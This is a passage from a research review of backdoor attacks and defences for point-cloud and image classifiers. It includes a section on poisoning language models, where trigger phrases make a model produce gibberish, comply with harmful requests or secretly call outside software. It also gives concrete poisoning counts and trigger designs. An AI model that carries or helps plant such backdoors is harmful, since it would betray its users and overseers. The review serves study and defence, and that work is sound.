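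For each class, such as chairs, the defender looks for the location closest to the objects where one added point makes the model misclassify at least 90% of them. A location very close to the chairs suggests a backdoor. But some clean models also have such weak spots, especially between similar classes, so Xiang and colleagues combine three measurements into one score:

$$r = w\,\frac{r_t}{r_s}$$

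Here r_s is the location's average distance from the chairs, and r_t is its distance from objects of the class that the model mistakes them for. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is high if the best location for each chair lies in much the same direction as the best location for the whole group. A planted backdoor might have w = 0.9, r_t = 0.4 and r_s = 0.1, which gives a score of 3.6. A natural weak spot tends to lie near both classes and to vary between objects. With w = 0.5, r_t = 0.12 and the same r_s, its score would be only 0.6. The defender flags the model if its highest score would have less than a 5% chance of arising among ordinary classes.

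The detector caught eight of nine backdoored classifiers, identified the right target each time and raised no false alarms on nine clean ones. It narrowly missed the ninth, with a probability of 5.4%. All nine attacks used the team's own cluster, and the attacker did not try to evade the search. A rotation or a smooth warp adds no points, so a search for an added point might well miss it.

### Damaging the object to expose the trigger

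Some defences test each object as it arrives. *PointCRT* (2023) corrupts an object in several ways, with increasing severity, and records when the model's answer changes. For example, a clean chair might lose its label at severity 2 under one kind of corruption and 3 under another, while a chair with a trigger keeps the target label until severity 5 under both. A classifier then uses these numbers to identify suspicious objects. On average, the method ranks a random object with a trigger as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 93% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the rate of false alarms at a particular setting.

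The *PointCRT* abstract describes the method as free of assumptions about the trigger, but Ning and colleagues point out that both PointCRT and STRIP rely on the trigger still working when the object is damaged or mixed with another.

*CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) aims to recover the right label as well as detect the trigger. The method divides the space around an object into eight blocks and removes one block at a time, which gives eight partial objects. It repeats this with the dividing planes turned by 45° about each of the three axes, for 32 partial objects. If a small cluster of points makes the model classify a person as a car, removing the block containing it should restore the label "person". Ideally, this happens once in each group of eight, so the 32 classifications give 28 votes for "car" and four for "person". When the votes suggest a trigger, CloudFort therefore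 chooses the label whose count is closest to four.

Lan and colleagues tested this defence against Xiang and colleagues' cluster trigger on three networks and eight pairs of classes from ModelNet40. Attack success was at most 14% for seven pairs, but between 63% and 94% when the attacker wanted cars classified as plants. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model represents cars and plants too similarly, but their evidence is thin, because only one car fell among the plants in a plot of the model's features. When they changed the target to flower pots or bathtubs, success on PointNet dropped to 6% and 18% respectively.

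They also say that CloudFort preserves accuracy on clean objects. With the defence, PointNet's clean accuracy was 79% to 82%, whereas its designers reported 89% for the full network on the same dataset, so the defence may reduce accuracy substantially. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the defence, or any trigger other than the cluster. Removing one block would not undo a rotation or a warp, because these change the whole object. Two balls in different blocks, as in STONE, might also survive. Rebuilding the object might work better against such triggers, and Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 defence by Lian, Du and colleagues that restores objects using a second type of data.

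## What do these results add to the evidence on backdoors in other models?

Much of the evidence that physical objects can trigger a backdoor comes from studies of faces, and researchers used rotation as a trigger on point clouds before they tried it on photographs. The two fields provide much less evidence about how much poisoned data an attack needs, because their experiments rarely vary the size of the training set separately from the amount of poisoned data. Most of their other findings match earlier work on ordinary images.

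### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Xiang and colleagues' cluster attack used 15 poisoned point clouds among 8,843 clean ones. Poisoning a dataset of a million shapes would also take 15 if success depends on the number of poisoned samples, but about 1,700 if it depends on their share of the dataset. The first possibility is more worrying because a bigger dataset would give no extra protection.

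Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of all four sizes learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

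In that experiment the models and the datasets grew together, so larger models might learn more from each poisoned document and make up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by fine-tuning a single model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, while varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

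The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and other studies of language models found very different numbers of poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough in a model with 7 billion. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a model secretly call outside software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned.

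Clean training data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on number sequences learned to answer in German when a prompt began with the name Michael, but only if the training data mixed poisoned sequences with clean ones. Without clean sequences, the model answered in German in at most 4% of responses, even when trained on twenty times as many poisoned ones.

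Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In one comparison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors were weak after such training. Given 32 attempts at each task, the models showed the attacker's behaviour at least once on at most 12.5% of tasks.

### Why faces and point clouds don't settle it

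Most of the face and point-cloud studies kept the training set fixed and varied only the number of poisoned examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. These include Xiang and colleagues' study, in which eight poisoned clouds were enough, and Xinyun Chen and colleagues' study, in which the attack used about 50 photographs. Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of each of three point-cloud datasets of different sizes, but their attack worked nearly every time on all three, so the results don't show at what point it would start to fail.

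Two comparisons bear on whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned photographs or their share of the training data. In the make-up study, a faint warp mostly failed on the smaller face collection but nearly always worked on the larger one at the same poisoning rate. The larger collection had up to 30 times as many poisoned photographs, which is evidence against the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed share. In the sunglasses study, adding 65 public figures whose photographs the attacker could not poison left sunglasses as effective as before but weakened white tape, so diluting the poisoned photographs may matter for weak triggers. Both comparisons also changed the number of people, which may have affected the results.

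The language-model results also suggest another explanation for Le Roux and colleagues' test on face embeddings, where the attack's success rate collapsed when the poisoning rate fell from 0.05% to 0.01%. They attributed this to the longer gaps between poisoned photographs, but the number of poisoned photographs also fell by four fifths and may have dropped below the minimum needed to implant the backdoor.

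Counts of poisoned examples are hard to compare across fields because training a classifier usually takes many passes through the data. If a point-cloud classifier is trained for 50 passes, 15 poisoned clouds amount to 750 exposures. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their model on each example only once.

There may be no general minimum number of poisoned examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor these models, even if the attacker doesn't know the individual clean examples. Researchers would therefore have to measure the minimum for each kind of model and trigger. For point clouds, a direct test would hold the number of poisoned clouds at 15 while increasing the clean data from, say, 1,000 shapes to 100,000.

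### From a bright pixel to a bent chair

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a picture of a handwritten digit as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of getting one digit misread as another, and the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time in each. That corner was dark in every clean picture, so no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor.

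Later triggers covered the whole picture. *WaNet* picks small random shifts for a 4 × 4 grid of control points, interpolates smoothly between them and applies the same warp to every poisoned picture. One pixel might take its colour from 0.4 pixels to its left, and the next from 0.5 pixels away. The trigger succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on digits, small objects, traffic signs and facial attributes.

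At first, the networks learned to detect faint pixel traces from the resampling instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse easily caught these networks. The researchers solved this by also training on pictures with other random warps and correct labels.

Gao and colleagues' warping trigger for point clouds works much like the one in *WaNet*, and in the main tests it uses 16 anchor points, the same number as *WaNet*'s grid. But a point cloud has no pixels to resample, so it should not contain traces of resampling. The attacker also only needs to contribute data, whereas the attacker in *WaNet* controls the whole training process.

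Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, cited Li and colleagues' use of rotation as a trigger on point clouds and applied it to photographs of traffic signs, faces and everyday objects. They found that randomly rotating the training pictures protects against trigger angles within the range of those rotations, but can fail against angles outside it and sometimes makes them more effective. The protection within that range matches Gao and colleagues' results for point clouds.

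*WaNet* rejects rotation and other simple transformations as triggers because changes in camera viewpoint already produce them in ordinary photographs. Wu and colleagues point out that a stop sign tilted by 45° is still rare. The two arguments are compatible. A signal can serve as a trigger if it is rare in clean data and the network can detect it. A chair turned by 10° is rare in ModelNet10, but probably not in scans of real rooms.

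Rotation and surface warping in 3D therefore apply an existing idea to another form of data. Warping a photograph changes only the picture, but a warped point cloud describes a differently shaped object that someone could in principle build, and this difference could matter in practice.

Image research shows a similar link between how a trigger looks and how much of the input it covers. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies the triggers of 20 attacks. All 12 triggers labelled invisible cover the whole image, while seven of the eight visible ones are confined to a small area. The ball, the rotation and the warp fit this pattern, but the single added point in *PointBA* is local and probably hard to see. The label "invisible" is loose, since it includes blending, the method behind the faintly visible Hello Kitty pattern.

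*RPP* (2026) reports that backdoor attacks on images are also less successful when the trigger is faint and the poisoning rate is low, both at once. This agrees with the results for blended noise on faces.

Some newer triggers involve more than a single object or pattern. In *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on object detectors, the trigger is a relation between two things, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. Success levelled off once more than 0.9% of the data was poisoned. The nearest equivalent for faces is Raj and colleagues' backdoor, which requires two accessories at once. Plain patches are still used as a baseline, such as the white square of 3 by 3 pixels in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026).

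### Cones, mud and jeans

*BadNets* reports that digitally added stickers made a network misread stop signs as speed-limit signs 90% to 94% of the time, but its only physical evidence was one photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note, which also fooled the network. *WaNet* reports a 96% success rate on 50 warped pictures photographed from a screen. This shows that the warp survives a camera, but the attacker still has to edit the picture first. The face studies went further by testing several objects on several people.

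The closest comparison is with lane detection, which finds the lane markings in a car's camera images. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying down. They digitally added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training pictures. In digital tests, the cones turned the predicted direction of travel by an average of 18.5° to 25.7°, depending on the model, compared with 3.1° or less for models without a backdoor. Using 100 poisoned pictures instead of 20 increased the average turn by at most 5°.

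In a test with real cones, an unmanned vehicle turned the wrong way and hit roadside trees. The paper gives examples of such tests but no success rate. Like the results with pasted sunglasses, these examples show that a model trained on digital imitations of an object can respond to the real one.

Han and colleagues also showed that a trigger that is obvious on the road can be invisible to anyone inspecting the training data. In a second version of their attack, the poisoned pictures look normal and have correct labels, but the cones appear when the training software shrinks the pictures.

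Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, found that an attack triggered by cones was fragile. Its score is the share of lane points that land close to where the attacker wants them. On one model, the score fell from 94% to 55% when the cones moved, and to 51% in simulated sunlight. Attacks that seem to have no effect still score about 53%, so the attack failed almost completely in both cases.

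Their own trigger, a scatter of brown pixels that imitates mud, was placed at random positions in training and still scored 87% after being moved. In a laboratory, a small robot car left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs with mud stickers on the road, 75% to 85% with a dirty lens and 5% to 10% with neither. Each figure comes from 20 runs. The team did not report the same runs with a clean model, which might also leave the lane when the lens is dirty. Still, varying the trigger's position in training seems to help, as it did for the ball in point clouds.

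Staging photographs takes a lot of work, so Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for possible triggers in two public image collections, Open Images and ImageNet. They searched for objects that often appear alongside many others, then selected classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another. Jeans, for example, appear in many photographs of guitars, motorcycles and horses. Giving those photographs the target's label creates poisoned data without any editing. With 20% of the data poisoned, they measured the following averages, in percent:

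| Collection | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 79 | 72 | 68 |
| ImageNet | 81 | 70 | 58 |

The results don't support the paper's claim that such models are equivalent in behaviour to those trained on specially staged photographs, since sunglasses and bandanas on faces succeeded at least 94% of the time and reduced accuracy much less. A likely reason for the difference is that jeans vary in size, position and how much of them is visible, while sunglasses sit in nearly the same place on every face. The results for faces are therefore probably close to the best that an everyday object can achieve, and a poor guide to objects in ordinary scenes.

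### What is new, and what doesn't transfer

Apart from rotation, two results have no close counterpart in the image and language studies discussed here. Ning and colleagues' trigger changes the reflected intensity of a point cloud but not its shape. Backdoored face-comparison networks can match two people who wear the same trigger, even if neither was in the training data.

The defences that fail against worn objects in face recognition also fail outside it. When Wenger and colleagues tested the same four defences on their naturally occurring triggers, Neural Cleanse identified the target in only 16% of models. Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poisoned photographs, but removing them and retraining lowered attack success by only 4% on average. None of the four worked consistently against rotated photographs either.

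Findings about patches don't always apply to worn objects. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only when a sticker was on a traffic sign, whereas photographs with worn triggers activated many of the same neurons as clean photographs. Other results apply to only one form of data. Density matching, for example, has no use in photographs because they don't go through outlier removal.

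Research on ordinary images also shows why researchers need a clean model for comparison. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 "natural" backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet that nobody had deliberately poisoned. The unpoisoned face model that sometimes mistook a volunteer in sunglasses for someone else may be a similar case.

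Results are also easier to compare in image research than in point-cloud research. *BackdoorBench* tests its 20 attacks against 32 defences in a common set-up, with 11,492 combinations in all. The 2025 review *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* sorts defences by the kinds of attack they could plausibly counter, to show where the gaps are. Sorting point-cloud defences in the same way would be useful, because some have been tested only against triggers made of an added cluster of points.
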